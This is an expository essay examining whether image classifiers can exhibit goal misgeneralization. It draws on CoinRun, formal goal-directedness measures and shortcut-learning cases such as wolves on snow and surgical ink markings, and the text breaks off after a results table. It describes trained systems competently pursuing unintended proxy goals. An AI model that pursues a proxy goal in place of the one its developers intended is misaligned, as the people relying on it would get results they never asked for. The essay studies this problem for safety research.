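# Can a supervised classification benchmark show goal misgeneralization?

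## Two ways to fail in new conditions, and why classifiers are disputed

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained machine-learning system meets conditions unlike those of its training and keeps its skills, but uses them to pursue a goal that nobody intended. More often the skills themselves break down, which is a capability failure. Researchers first demonstrated goal misgeneralization in agents that play simple video games, where the idea is fairly easy to accept because anyone watching can see the agent skillfully pursue the wrong goal. The idea is harder to apply to image classifiers. They also go wrong in new conditions, but they output only a label, and it is far from obvious that a wrong label can ever amount to a wrong goal.

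### Classifiers, accuracy and shift

A classifier is a learned function that assigns each input one label from a set of possible labels, called its label space. Suppose a developer wants to sort photographs into "cow" and "camel". The developer collects thousands of correctly labeled photographs and adjusts the classifier until its answers match the labels. The intended target, meaning what the developer wants the classifier to detect, is the animal.

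The usual score is accuracy: the number of correct labels divided by the number of inputs. For n inputs, with f(xᵢ) the classifier's label for input i and yᵢ the correct one,

accuracy = (1/n) × Σ 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ],

where the bracketed term is 1 if the two labels match and 0 if they don't. A classifier that labels 970 of 1,000 photographs correctly has an accuracy of 97%.

Most photographs of cows show grass, and most photographs of camels show sand. Suppose this holds for 970 of every 1,000 photographs in the developer's collection, and the other 30 show the animal on the "wrong" ground. Then a classifier that responds only to the ground also scores 97%. The ground is a proxy target, which is something that matched the intended target in training but may not match it later. A distinguishing input is one for which the two targets give different answers, such as a cow on a beach.

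A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs in training and the inputs in use. For example, classifiers trained on cows in Alpine pastures typically fail on a cow on a sandy beach. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) mentions this example, which is familiar in the field.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about how rare distinguishing situations must be before an agent's training can settle on the proxy. An agent's policy, the rule by which it picks actions, is scored between 0 and 1. Let α be the share of distinguishing situations in training, and let ε be the shortfall from the best possible score that training tolerates. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses nothing in ordinary situations and at most 1 in each distinguishing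 one, so it loses at most α on average. If α ≤ ε, training can therefore end on that policy. In deployment, let distinguishing situations make up a share β, and suppose that in each of them pursuing the proxy can lower the score by more than C. Then some proxy-pursuing policy that training could end on falls short of the best score by more than β × C. The same arithmetic applies to the photographs, where α is 0.03 and a developer who accepts 97% has set ε to 0.03. The theorem shows only that the bad outcome is possible. Which policy training actually favours depends on the learning method, which the proof does not cover.

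### Robustness as two quantities

*2-D Robustness*, a short forum post by Vladimir Mikulik (2019), proposed two axes for robustness, which he loosely called "capabilities" and "alignment". Engineers tend to treat robustness as one number, the drop in score between familiar and unfamiliar conditions. Mikulik developed the idea from his work with Joar Skalse, Chris van Merwijk and Evan Hubinger on mesa-optimisers, which are learned systems that themselves search for ways to achieve some objective. Training selects such a system for doing well on the designers' objective, so Mikulik expected it to behave well in familiar conditions. In unfamiliar ones, it might score badly because it breaks and no longer does anything well, or because it competently achieves a different objective.

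Mikulik concluded from this that more robustness is not always better. Robust capabilities are good only to the extent that alignment is equally robust, and people might prefer some systems to be totally confused in a new situation rather than competent at the wrong thing.

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, later gave the example of a system that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts what will happen after each action and one that scores the predicted outcomes. Better predictions should mean fewer capability failures. But if the scoring part has a systematic bias, better predictions can make goal misgeneralization worse, because the system plans more competently toward the wrong outcome. So the usual remedy for poor generalization may do nothing, or do harm, and an engineer would want to know which failure has occurred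 before applying it.

Researchers can compute the one-number version by comparing performance on the intended objective inside and outside the training conditions, but Mikulik acknowledged that he had no obvious way to measure his two axes. A commenter under the post suggested a way to measure capability. Researchers would infer from the system's behaviour in new conditions what reward it seems to pursue, train a fresh system to do equally well on that reward, and count the training steps. This could work, but it requires first working out the system's apparent target, which is half of what they wanted to measure.

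The two axes can also overlap in real systems. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes them as competence at implementing targets and validity of the targets. It points out that, in agents that propose and check their own targets, judging whether a target is reachable is itself a skill. Improving that judgement reduces both kinds of failure.

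### Two definitions

Koch and Langosco's group called the second kind of failure an "objective robustness failure" in 2021. By 2022 they had switched to "goal misgeneralization", a name they credit to Rohin Shah. Langosco and colleagues (2022) define goal misgeneralization as occurring when, under distribution shift, an agent's behaviour is goal-directed but earns low reward. If the agent earns low reward and its behaviour isn't goal-directed, the failure is one of capability. An agent's behavioural objective is the one it appears to optimize, judged from its behaviour alone, so identifying it doesn't require finding it inside the network.

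This definition is for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by taking actions and receiving rewards, and the group's formula for goal-directedness concerns paths through a grid. Classifiers are trained by supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples labeled with correct answers. Langosco and colleagues thought it was formally possible to separate the two failures in reinforcement learning but difficult in supervised learning.

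Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, cast a wider net. Their framework needs only inputs, outputs and a way of scoring them, so the outputs can be an agent's actions or a classifier's labels. They count a failure as goal misgeneralization if three things hold in the new conditions:

- The model is capable of the intended task. The criterion is a quick-tuning test: slight tuning makes the model do the task well, compared with what learning it from scratch would take.
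- The model's behaviour does not fit the intended goal.
- Its behaviour does fit some other goal, in the sense that it already performs another task well without any tuning.

None of this requires an inner representation of a goal. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022), a companion article for general readers, summarizes goal misgeneralization as a system's capabilities generalizing while its goal does not generalize as desired.

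On the beach, the ground-tracking classifier meets two of the three conditions for goal misgeneralization. It labels cows on sand as camels, so its behaviour does not fit cow detection, and it sorts grass from sand almost perfectly, so its behaviour fits another task. Testing the third condition, that it was capable of the intended task, takes an experiment. The developer could tune it on, say, fifty photographs of cows on sand and camels on grass. If it soon sorted animals well, where an untrained network would need thousands of photographs, then it already had most of the capability it needed, and the failure would count as goal misgeneralization. If it improved no faster than the untrained network, the failure would not count.

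Langosco and colleagues' 2022 reinforcement-learning definition requires competence at whatever the system is actually pursuing. Shah, Varma and colleagues also require competence at the task the designers intended. A system that is highly skilled at the proxy but has no skill at the intended task could satisfy the first definition and fail Shah, Varma and colleagues' quick-tuning test.

More recent formal work has mostly studied agents. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), for example, proves a result about agents whose training cannot distinguish between two objectives because the same policies are best for both. When the objectives later diverge sharply, an agent that is robustly capable at the wrong one goal-misgeneralizes, and nothing in training ruled that agent out. The result could be adapted to the cows and camels example, but that would take extra work and might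 not satisfy a sceptic.

### The sceptical argument

The doubts about classifiers turn up in scattered remarks. One commenter under Mikulik's post, for instance, treated a misread picture of a panda as a capability problem because the system was "only a classifier". Put together, the doubts make an argument. What follows is a reconstruction, and the people whose remarks feed into it need not accept the whole:

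1. A classifier can do one thing, which is to assign each input a label from its label space. The label space fixes what the system can do.
2. Every label it assigns is either right or wrong.
3. Accuracy counts the wrong ones and keeps no other record of them.
4. A classifier that has lost its skill assigns wrong labels, and so does a classifier with a wrong target.
5. So accuracy cannot separate lost skill from a wrong target.

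This is correct as a point about the formula. Suppose a test has 1,000 photographs, half with the animals on their usual ground and half with the grounds swapped. The ground-tracking classifier gets all 500 ordinary photographs right and all 500 swapped ones wrong, so its accuracy is 50%. A second classifier cannot handle images from the new camera at all, and its answers are in effect guesses. It gets about 250 right in each half, so its accuracy is also about 50%. The two scores are about the same, although the failures are very different in Mikulik's account.

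Scoring the two halves separately breaks the tie, because the ground-tracker gets 100% on one and 0% on the other, while the guesser gets roughly 50% on both. But this requires knowing which photographs are swapped, and the accuracy formula doesn't include that information. Having only two labels also helps, because a wrong answer for a cow on sand can only be "camel", the label that matches the ground. With a thousand labels, 999 are wrong for any given photograph, so a score of 0% on the swapped half wouldn't show whether the classifier had followed the ground, some other feature, or nothing in particular.

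The sceptical argument can mean either the strong claim that a classifier has no goal that could be wrong, or the weak claim that it may have one but accuracy cannot reveal it. The numbered premises imply only the weak claim. To reach the strong one, a sceptic has to add a premise about what having a goal requires, such as an internal search for outcomes that meet some objective. The commenter on the panda reasoned this way, concluding that there was only a capability problem because there was no mesa-optimiser.

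Shah, Varma and colleagues do not accept that addition. Their definition requires only that the behaviour fits a task, and in an appendix they interpret some classifiers as having misgeneralized goals. Koch and colleagues also don't require an explicit inner objective, though they wrote their definition for agents with rewards. Neither definition therefore gives the strong claim much support. The claim could still be true if both definitions are too broad, and there is some reason to worry that they are, since with enough ingenuity one can find a goal to fit almost any behaviour. Test scores can't settle this, because the dispute is about what the word "goal" should mean.

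The premise about the label space is weaker than it seems, because a game agent also picks from a fixed list of moves at every step. But the agent makes many moves in sequence, so an observer can watch it avoid obstacles, which is evidence of skill, and separately watch where it ends up, which is evidence of its target. A classifier gives only one label per photograph, and the observer has to infer both skill and target from that label. This seems to be the real difficulty with classifiers, and it supports the weak claim. The length of the list does affect how much harm a wrong objective can do. Koch and colleagues worry about goal misgeneralization because a capable agent with the wrong objective can bring about arbitrarily bad situations, whereas the animal sorter can do no worse than output a wrong label, such as "camel".

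Among named researchers, Langosco and colleagues come closest to the weak claim. They remark that the two failures are difficult to separate in supervised learning, which is weaker than saying they are impossible to separate. Abdel Sadek and colleagues take a position in between. They call goal misgeneralization similar to shortcut learning, the supervised-learning term for relying on a feature that works in training and fails elsewhere. But they reserve the newer term for shortcuts in the reward function that a system seems to pursue, as opposed to shortcuts in how it behaves. On that reading, the ground-tracking classifier is similar to goal misgeneralization, but counting it as a case would require further argument.

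Whether classifiers count affects how much evidence there is for goal misgeneralization. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking*, found the examples sparse, open to interpretation, and often hard to tell from capability failures. Hadshar was unsure whether the evidence was thin because AI systems don't fail in this way or because only more goal-directed systems will. If classifiers count, the examples are no longer sparse, because reliance on brittle features is a very common reason for classifiers to fail in new conditions, but the examples might be just as open to interpretation.

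## A game agent that runs past the coin

CoinRun is a platform game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. It belongs to Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games with procedurally generated levels, so an agent can't do well by memorizing one layout. Researchers used CoinRun for one of the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, and it illustrates what a long run of actions can reveal about a system that a single label may not.

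### Moving the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps. The agent received only screen pixels as input. Its only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which also ended the level. In every training level, the coin sat at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place the agent could reach.

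The agent generally ran straight past the coin. It still avoided the obstacles and reached the right-hand end of the level, so it had kept its skills despite the change. In the slides for their conference talk, Langosco and colleagues show this alongside a capability failure in the same game, where a change of contrast corrupts the agent's view of the screen. Anyone watching could tell an agent that runs into the first enemy from one that runs past the coin. But both get no reward, so reward can't distinguish them, just as accuracy couldn't distinguish the ground-tracking classifier from the guesser.

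The researchers also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in different percentages of their training levels. Randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of levels made the agent much less likely to miss it in the test, and more randomization helped further. Each agent learned from scratch on its own mix of levels, so this isn't the quick-tuning test. Still, it suggests that the original agent lacked information about what the coin was for, not the ability to reach it.

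A randomly placed coin sometimes lies directly in the agent's path, so even an agent that couldn't see coins would collect a few. Langosco and colleagues estimated how many by treating the coin as invisible. The agent trained only on levels with the coin at the end missed coins less often than this estimate implies, so the coin seems to have had a small effect on its behavior, and "ignores the coin" is a slight exaggeration.

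### Which wrong target?

Every training level ended in a wall, so the agent may have learned to run to the wall rather than to run to the right. The training method uses two learned parts, an actor that picks the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is coming. The critic's estimates gave some reason to suspect that the agent had learned to run to the wall. Across 950 images, they were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference.

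The researchers therefore built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. An agent whose goal was the wall should stop there, or come back after overshooting. This agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time, even though the critic's value estimate peaked just before the wall. The actor had apparently learned "move right" and the critic something closer to "be at the wall", so neither had learned "get the coin".

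An observer usually can't tell from one odd run which wrong target the agent is pursuing. The observer has to guess the possible targets, then watch the agent in a situation where those targets would lead to different behaviour.

The results are less clear in another of the group's games, where the agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only the chests earn reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it had no use for. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only display its inventory. Pursuing surplus keys looks like a wrong target, but pursuing a picture of a key looks more like a failure of skill, and both can occur in the same run.

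### The agents-and-devices formula

Langosco and colleagues borrowed a method from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) to turn a spectator's judgement into a definition. The method builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that people predict some things from their mechanics and others from their apparent beliefs and desires. It compares two kinds of description. A device description is a rule that gives an output for each input. An agent description consists of an objective and the outputs that follow from optimizing it. The better description gives the observed behaviour a higher probability.

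In the notation of the CoinRun researchers:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) × η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) × η_dev(d)

Here τ is a trajectory, the record of what the system observed and did, and R is a candidate goal, written as a reward function. The prior η_agt(R) is the weight the observer gives R before seeing any behaviour, and these weights sum to 1. p_agt(τ | R) is the probability that a system pursuing R would produce this trajectory. Summing over all goals gives the probability of the trajectory if the system is pursuing one of them. The formula for devices is the same, with fixed rules d in place of goals.

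A policy then undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the new conditions and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over its trajectories. For an observer who initially considers agents and devices equally likely, the probability that the system is an agent is p_agt / (p_agt + p_dev).

Langosco and colleagues tried this on a grid of 20 by 20 squares, some of them walls. Each accessible square gave one candidate goal, which was to reach that square. Another candidate was to reach whichever square held the actual goal, and all candidates had equal weight. They assumed that a system pursuing a goal makes a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move otherwise, and they averaged over every ε from 0 to 1 to include clumsy agents. A device was a table with a move for each kind of square it might face (empty, wall, start or goal). All tables had equal weight, with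 the same allowance for mistakes.

They then scored four kinds of trajectory. A script produced these rather than a trained agent, so the exercise checks the formula but adds no evidence about CoinRun. The scores are negative logarithms of the probabilities, so a lower score means a better prediction.

| Scripted behaviour | As agent | As device | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
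| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved (goal misgeneralization) | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Moves at random from an unfamiliar start (capability failure) | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

For the misgeneralizing policy the gap is 30 − 14.1 = 15.9. With natural logarithms, which Orseau and colleagues use, the agent description makes the behaviour e^15.9, or about 8 million, times more probable. For the capability failure the gap is 3 in the other direction, so the device description does about 20 times better. (That would put the probability of an agent at 0.047, and rounding in the 72 and 69 can account for the difference from 0.0674.)

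The capability failure is only narrowly classified as a device, because neither description predicts random movement well and the device description is only slightly better. The "device" label therefore doesn't mean that anyone has found a good rule for the behaviour.

A system can behave in an orderly way and still be better described as a device than as an agent. Orseau and colleagues scored systems under both descriptions, with lower scores indicating a better fit. A system that ran in circles for 25 steps scored 18.01 as a device and 37.48 as an agent, while one that went straight to a balloon scored 18.16 as a device and 11.31 as an agent. A third system, which turned whenever it met a wall, scored 20.09 as a device and 45.55 as an agent, because the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn" covers everything it did. However, the only candidate goals were the four balloons, so they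 did not test "avoid walls" as a goal.

### What planning adds

The agent description does so well in the grid because a goal that takes few words to state can determine a long path. Suppose a system takes 20 steps through 20 different squares of a 400-square maze, along the only shortest route to where it ends up. An observer who assumes a perfectly competent agent needs at most ln 400 ≈ 6.0 nats of information to specify which of the 400 squares is the goal, and can then work out all 20 moves without further information.

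Now suppose the observer uses a rule that lists a move for each of the 20 squares. With four possible moves per square, the rule's penalty is 20 × ln 4 = 27.7, which is 21.7 more than the goal's. This comparison is more favorable to devices than the published one because the rule can depend on the exact position, but the goal still scores much better.

The advantage disappears when the path is one step long. If the possible goals are spread evenly across the four directions, a quarter of them predict any given move, which gives a penalty of ln 4 = 1.39. The rule has the same one in four chance of listing that move, so its penalty is also 1.39.

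### A classifier takes one step

An image classifier always faces a one-step task. Its label has no effect on which photograph comes next, so there is nothing to plan.

The core of the argument that follows comes from Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were studying how a machine might infer what people want from what people do. One of their lemmas concerns a reward of 1 for taking the action that a given policy takes and 0 for any other action. Whatever the policy is, it is optimal for that reward, so long as the planner simply picks the action with the highest immediate reward. They don't discuss classifiers, and Langosco and colleagues don't apply their formula to them, so putting the two together is an inference and not a result from either paper. It goes like this:

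1. Take any classifier f. Define the reward R_f(x, y) as 1 if the answer y to input x is f(x), and 0 otherwise.
2. Each photograph is a separate one-step task. The best answer to x under R_f is f(x), so a perfect pursuer of R_f gives exactly the labels that f gives.
3. If both descriptions allow for slips in the same way, then p_agt(τ | R_f) = p_dev(τ | f) for every possible record of photographs and labels.
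4. If the observer also gives R_f the same prior weight as f, and does so for every f, the two sums are equal term by term and p_agt(τ) = p_dev(τ).

The definition requires p_agt to be greater, so on these assumptions no classifier can show goal misgeneralization. With 100 photographs, two labels, no slips and equal weight on all 2^100 possible labellings, the ground-tracker, the guesser and a classifier that gets every animal right all score 100 × ln 2 = 69.3, whether we describe them as agents or as fixed rules. The agent description therefore explains their behaviour no better than the fixed-rule description.

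A different measure supports the same conclusion without needing matched weights. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) score a policy by a ratio. The numerator is the chance of getting that policy by drawing a reward function at random and then choosing a near-optimal policy for it. The denominator is the chance of getting it by drawing a policy at random. In their small simulated worlds the two probabilities differ, because optimizing a reward tends to produce policies that reach more states and make fewer moves that lead straight back to where they started. Photographs have no such structure, so if someone draws rewards for labels at random, every label is equally likely to be the best one for a given photograph. Optimizing the reward is then equivalent to labelling at random, and the ratio should be 1 for every classifier.

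However, the link between a system's output and an outcome matters more than the number of steps. A system that printed a whole route through a maze at once would make only one decision, but "the route ends at the cheese" would still be a much shorter description than the route itself. That description is available because the layout of the maze determines where a route leads. Orseau and colleagues give a related example, the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo. It takes in a board position and puts out a move, much as a classifier takes in a photograph and puts out a label, and it can play at a high level without searching ahead. They think it still strongly invites a description in terms of goals, because "it wants to win at the game of go" is so much simpler than a huge list of weights. The rules of Go connect each move to winning or losing, whereas nothing comparable happens to the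 label "camel" once the classifier has produced it.

### How far the result depends on the priors

The tie depends on giving goals and rules matching weights, which an observer may not want to do. Suppose the observer considers only two goals, "label the animal" and "label the ground", and weights them equally, but still treats all 2^100 labellings as equally likely rules. The negative log probability of the ground-tracker's labels is then ln 2 = 0.69 under the agent description and 100 ln 2 = 69.3 under the device description, so the agent description fits them much better.

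But the observer could just as well have allowed only two rules, "respond to the animal" and "respond to the ground", and counted all 2^100 reward functions as possible goals. The device description would then win by the same margin on the same labels. The classifier is the same in both cases, so the reversal comes only from which list the observer chose to keep short.

Giving simpler descriptions more weight is less arbitrary, but it barely breaks the tie. A program for R_f needs little more than a program for f and a check that two labels match, and a program for f needs little more than a program for R_f and a search for the best label. Armstrong and Mindermann prove more generally that such trick rewards are among the simplest explanations of any behaviour. Any small difference in length that remains is constant, so adding ten thousand photographs would not increase it.

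This also weakens the gridworld result, making it harder to use the formula to separate agents cleanly from classifiers. If rules can be arbitrary programs, one of those programs contains a planner and a goal. Orseau and colleagues point out that describing an agent as a device then adds at most the fixed length of the planner to the description. The margins in the table are large partly because the devices there are simple tables that can't plan. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing programs for running time as well as length. But the time their agents spend planning isn't counted, so under that prior everything may look like an agent, and they propose an extra penalty on goals to compensate.

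So the verdict depends on the priors in both settings, but more so with a classifier, where the priors alone determine it. For the game agent, given the devices that Langosco and colleagues chose, an observer would need to start at 8 million to 1 against agents to have any doubt after seeing the misgeneralizing trajectory. Langosco and colleagues call their definition "practically limited" because useful priors over goals are hard to define and the computation soon becomes intractable in large environments.

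### A measure that gives credit for one step

A single decision can count as goal-directed under at least one formal measure. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) define goal-directedness as how much better an observer can predict a system by assuming it optimizes a given utility function than by assuming it picks at random. They state that the measure's causal models cover single-decision classification tasks as well as sequences of moves.

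Their simplest example is a mouse that makes one move, with cheese either to its left or to its right. If it goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best goal-based prediction has an average log-probability of −0.50 and a random prediction has −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

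The same calculation works for the animal sorter. On the test where half the photographs have the usual ground and half have it swapped, the ground-tracker scores 0.69 for the utility "the label matches the ground". It scores 0 for "the label matches the animal", because it is right only half the time. The guesser scores about 0 on both. The measure therefore distinguishes two classifiers that both had 50% accuracy.

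That is a gain, but it doesn't refute the one-step argument, because MacDermott and colleagues compare a goal with random choice, not with a fixed rule. Their score shows that the labels follow the ground, but it doesn't settle whether to call that a goal. The observer also has to supply the utility function. With the trick reward R_f, every classifier that answers consistently would get the maximum score, since it is the unique best policy for its own R_f.

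The measure also treats reliably doing the opposite of a goal as just as goal-directed as achieving it. On the swapped photographs alone, the ground-tracker gets every animal wrong, so with two labels it would score 0.69 for both the ground and the animal. The observer also needs the ordinary photographs to tell which of the two it tracks.

They prove that a system can't be goal-directed toward something it can't causally influence, which limits what a classifier's goal could be. The sorter can influence whether its label matches the ground, but not whether there is a cow on the beach. So if it has a goal, the goal is about its own answers.

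Consistency across many choices, like planning, can make a goal description useful. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach particular objects in mazes, then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects. They gave each object a single score and predicted that the agent would more often go to the object with the higher score. For pairs held back when fitting the scores, the prediction was right 89.73% of the time. Training hadn't required this consistency, since each training maze held only one object to go for. The 24 scores summarize 276 comparisons because of the pattern in the agent's choices, not because of its routes. A similar summary might be possible for a system whose labels are choices among options with attributes, but "cow" and "camel" are not such options.

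### Bottle caps have objectives too

The trick reward works on any system, and this is the basis of a good reply to the one-step argument. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain a system's behaviour, and researchers sometimes formally define a behavioural objective as whatever a perfect version of this method would recover. If the method assumes that the behaviour is optimal, it will find an objective for anything. A stock example is a bottle cap, which optimizes the objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

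If an observer infers a system's objective from its behaviour in this way, the system can never do badly at that objective. A CoinRun agent that walks into an enemy counts as perfectly competent at walking into that enemy. Every failure, whether by an agent or a classifier, then counts as a goal failure rather than a capability failure. Measuring capability against the intended objective doesn't help, because some other objective will always fit an incapable agent's behaviour better than the intended one, so the agent will still count as a goal failure.

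The method could allow for mistakes, so that it recovers what the system was after and not simply what it did, but someone would then have to decide which actions are mistakes and which express a strange preference. Armstrong and Mindermann show that behaviour alone can't settle this, because for any behaviour and any reward function, some planning procedure would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem, since reversing both the reward function and the planner gives an about equally simple explanation of the same behaviour. The observer has to add assumptions about which goals are plausible and what counts as roughly rational.

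This seems right, and it means the difficulty isn't limited to classifiers. Saying that the CoinRun agent "really" wants to go right also relies on a judgement about which goals are worth considering. It may be more accurate to place failures on a spectrum, with clear cases at the ends and cases like the key icons in between.

The reply doesn't make the two settings equal, though. "Get to the end of the level" would be on almost anyone's list of plausible goals, and it accounts for hundreds of moves that the observer would otherwise have to explain one by one. "Sort by the ground" is an equally natural candidate, and labels can provide very strong evidence for it over guessing. If the classifier's answer matches the ground in all 500 of 500 swapped photographs, the chance of coin-flipping producing that result is 1 in 2^500. But the labels can't show whether sorting by the ground is the classifier's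 goal or just its rule. An engineer deciding whether to fix a broken skill or a wrong target may not need to know which it is.

### Agents need distinguishing situations too

All of this evidence about agents depended on moving the coin. While the coin stayed at the end of the level, "get the coin" and "run right" produced the same behaviour, so observers couldn't tell which goal an agent had learned. Training on those levels couldn't separate the two goals either. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, whose theorem on rare distinguishing situations covers agents trained for the best average score, also tested what share of training levels must distinguish the goals to prevent goal misgeneralization. They used three grid games with a mouse. In two of them, ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels produced goal misgeneralization until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the third, 1% was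 enough to prevent it. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold, and Langosco and colleagues hadn't tried smaller shares.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training agents to minimize worst-case regret instead. Regret is the gap between an agent's score in a level and the best score possible there. During training, an adversary looks for levels where the agent's regret is high. If the mouse runs to the corner and ignores the cheese, levels with the cheese elsewhere have high regret, so the adversary presents more of them until the mouse learns to go to the cheese. The researchers prove that an agent within ε of the best possible worst-case regret also comes within ε of the best score in deployment, for any mix of the levels that the adversary can choose from.

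In practice the methods only approximate this. In the game where the cheese is usually in the corner, all the regret-based methods generalized correctly when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training failed. The most flexible adversary did well in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 0.001%, but only when it could compute regret exactly. When it had to estimate regret in the game with keys and chests, it did worse than ordinary training.

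The guarantee assumes that developers can train in distinguishing levels once they have found them, and that the reward there reliably favours the intended goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that the second assumption mirrors those in work on spurious correlations in supervised learning, such as the correlation between cows and grass. For the animal sorter, it means having some photographs of cows on sand labelled "cow". When the researchers' starting mix contained no distinguishing levels, the adversary could help only if it could create them by editing other levels. Similarly, a developer with no photographs of cows on sand would have to take some.

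## Classifiers that detected snow, rulers and hospitals

Developers often train classifiers without the photographs that would separate the intended target from a proxy. In an appendix to *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues collect four examples from the literature. They write that spurious correlations in image classification, like the one between cows and grass, "can be viewed as goal misgeneralization". On their reading, each classifier ended up detecting something its designers hadn't intended:

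| Classifier | Meant to detect | Detects instead |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Tumors | Rulers |
| Chest X-rays | Pneumonia | The hospital |
| Faces | Criminals | Smiles |
| Wolves and huskies | Wolves | Snow |

The researchers list the same capability for all four, "image feature detection", which is so general that any image classifier that works at all has it. They list more specific skills for their own main examples. In one, a game agent should visit coloured spheres in the right order but instead follows a partner that visits them in the wrong order. Its listed capabilities are traversing the environment and imitating another agent, and an observer can see it getting around obstacles whichever spheres it visits.

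They set three requirements for those main examples. The model should behave well in training and badly in new conditions, without further tuning. It should still show clear capabilities in the new conditions. And it should score near-optimally on some non-trivial task, so that an observer can attribute a goal to it. They don't check the four classifiers against these requirements, but the original studies contain enough detail to try.

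### Wolves on snow

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to test whether LIME, their method for explaining single predictions, would help people notice the fault. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one image and shows which patches of the image contributed most to the label. They trained the classifier to tell wolves from huskies on only 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, and its features came from an early layer of a large image network that Google had already trained.

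On 60 further images, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. The researchers then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, and the two errors were a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. The ten predictions were therefore 80% accurate at identifying the animal and 100% accurate at detecting snow.

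At first, 10 of the 27 trained students trusted the classifier. Only 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using, although a rule based on snow fitted all ten predictions they saw. After they saw the LIME explanations for the same ten images, 3 trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned snow.

The classifier behaves badly on the two odd photographs, and it is near-optimal at sorting pictures by snow or a light patch. It is debatable whether that task is non-trivial, since checking the average brightness of the bottom of the picture might work almost as well. It is also hard to name a capability the classifier kept, other than detecting the snow.

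The classifier may also fail the quick-tuning test. Early layers of image networks mostly respond to edges, colours and simple textures, and a weighted sum of these may be unable to distinguish wolves from huskies, whatever the weights. If so, the classifier was never capable of the intended task, and its failure is a capability failure under Shah, Varma and colleagues' definition. Ribeiro and colleagues had no reason to test this, because they were studying students' trust in the classifier.

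The same paper describes a text classifier that failed for a similar reason. It sorted newsgroup posts by whether they were about atheism or Christianity, relying partly on message headers and authors' names. It scored 94.0% on held-out posts but only 57.3% on a balanced set of web pages about the two subjects, where guessing would get 50%. A version trained without many of those features scored 88.6% on the posts and 69.0% on the web pages, so a developer who compared the two on held-out posts would have chosen the one that did worse on the web pages.

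Web pages don't have newsgroup headers, so the proxy was mostly missing and the classifier had little else to go on. This looks like a capability failure, even though the mistake in training was the same as in the husky example. For goal misgeneralization, the classifier has to rely on a proxy that is still present in the new conditions, where it can lead to a wrong answer, as snow does behind a husky.

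### Rulers and ink

The ruler example comes from *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (Narla, Kuprel and colleagues, 2018), a three-page reply to two letters about automated diagnosis. Shah, Varma and colleagues cite it for the observation that the algorithm was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. A doctor may well be more inclined to measure a lesion that looks worrying, which would explain the link. But "more likely" could mean anything from a slight effect to complete reliance on rulers, and they give no rate, so the observation falls well short of showing that the algorithm learned to detect rulers.

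Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) later measured a similar effect properly in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*. They tested a classifier that was approved for medical use in Europe and trained on more than 120,000 magnified images of skin. They photographed 130 lesions (107 benign moles and 23 melanomas), first without and then with violet ink from a surgical marker. They also cropped the pictures to remove the ink.

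| Images | Melanomas flagged (of 23) | Moles wrongly flagged (of 107) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| Marked | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

The counts are calculated from the published percentages. AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen melanoma a higher score than a randomly chosen mole. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

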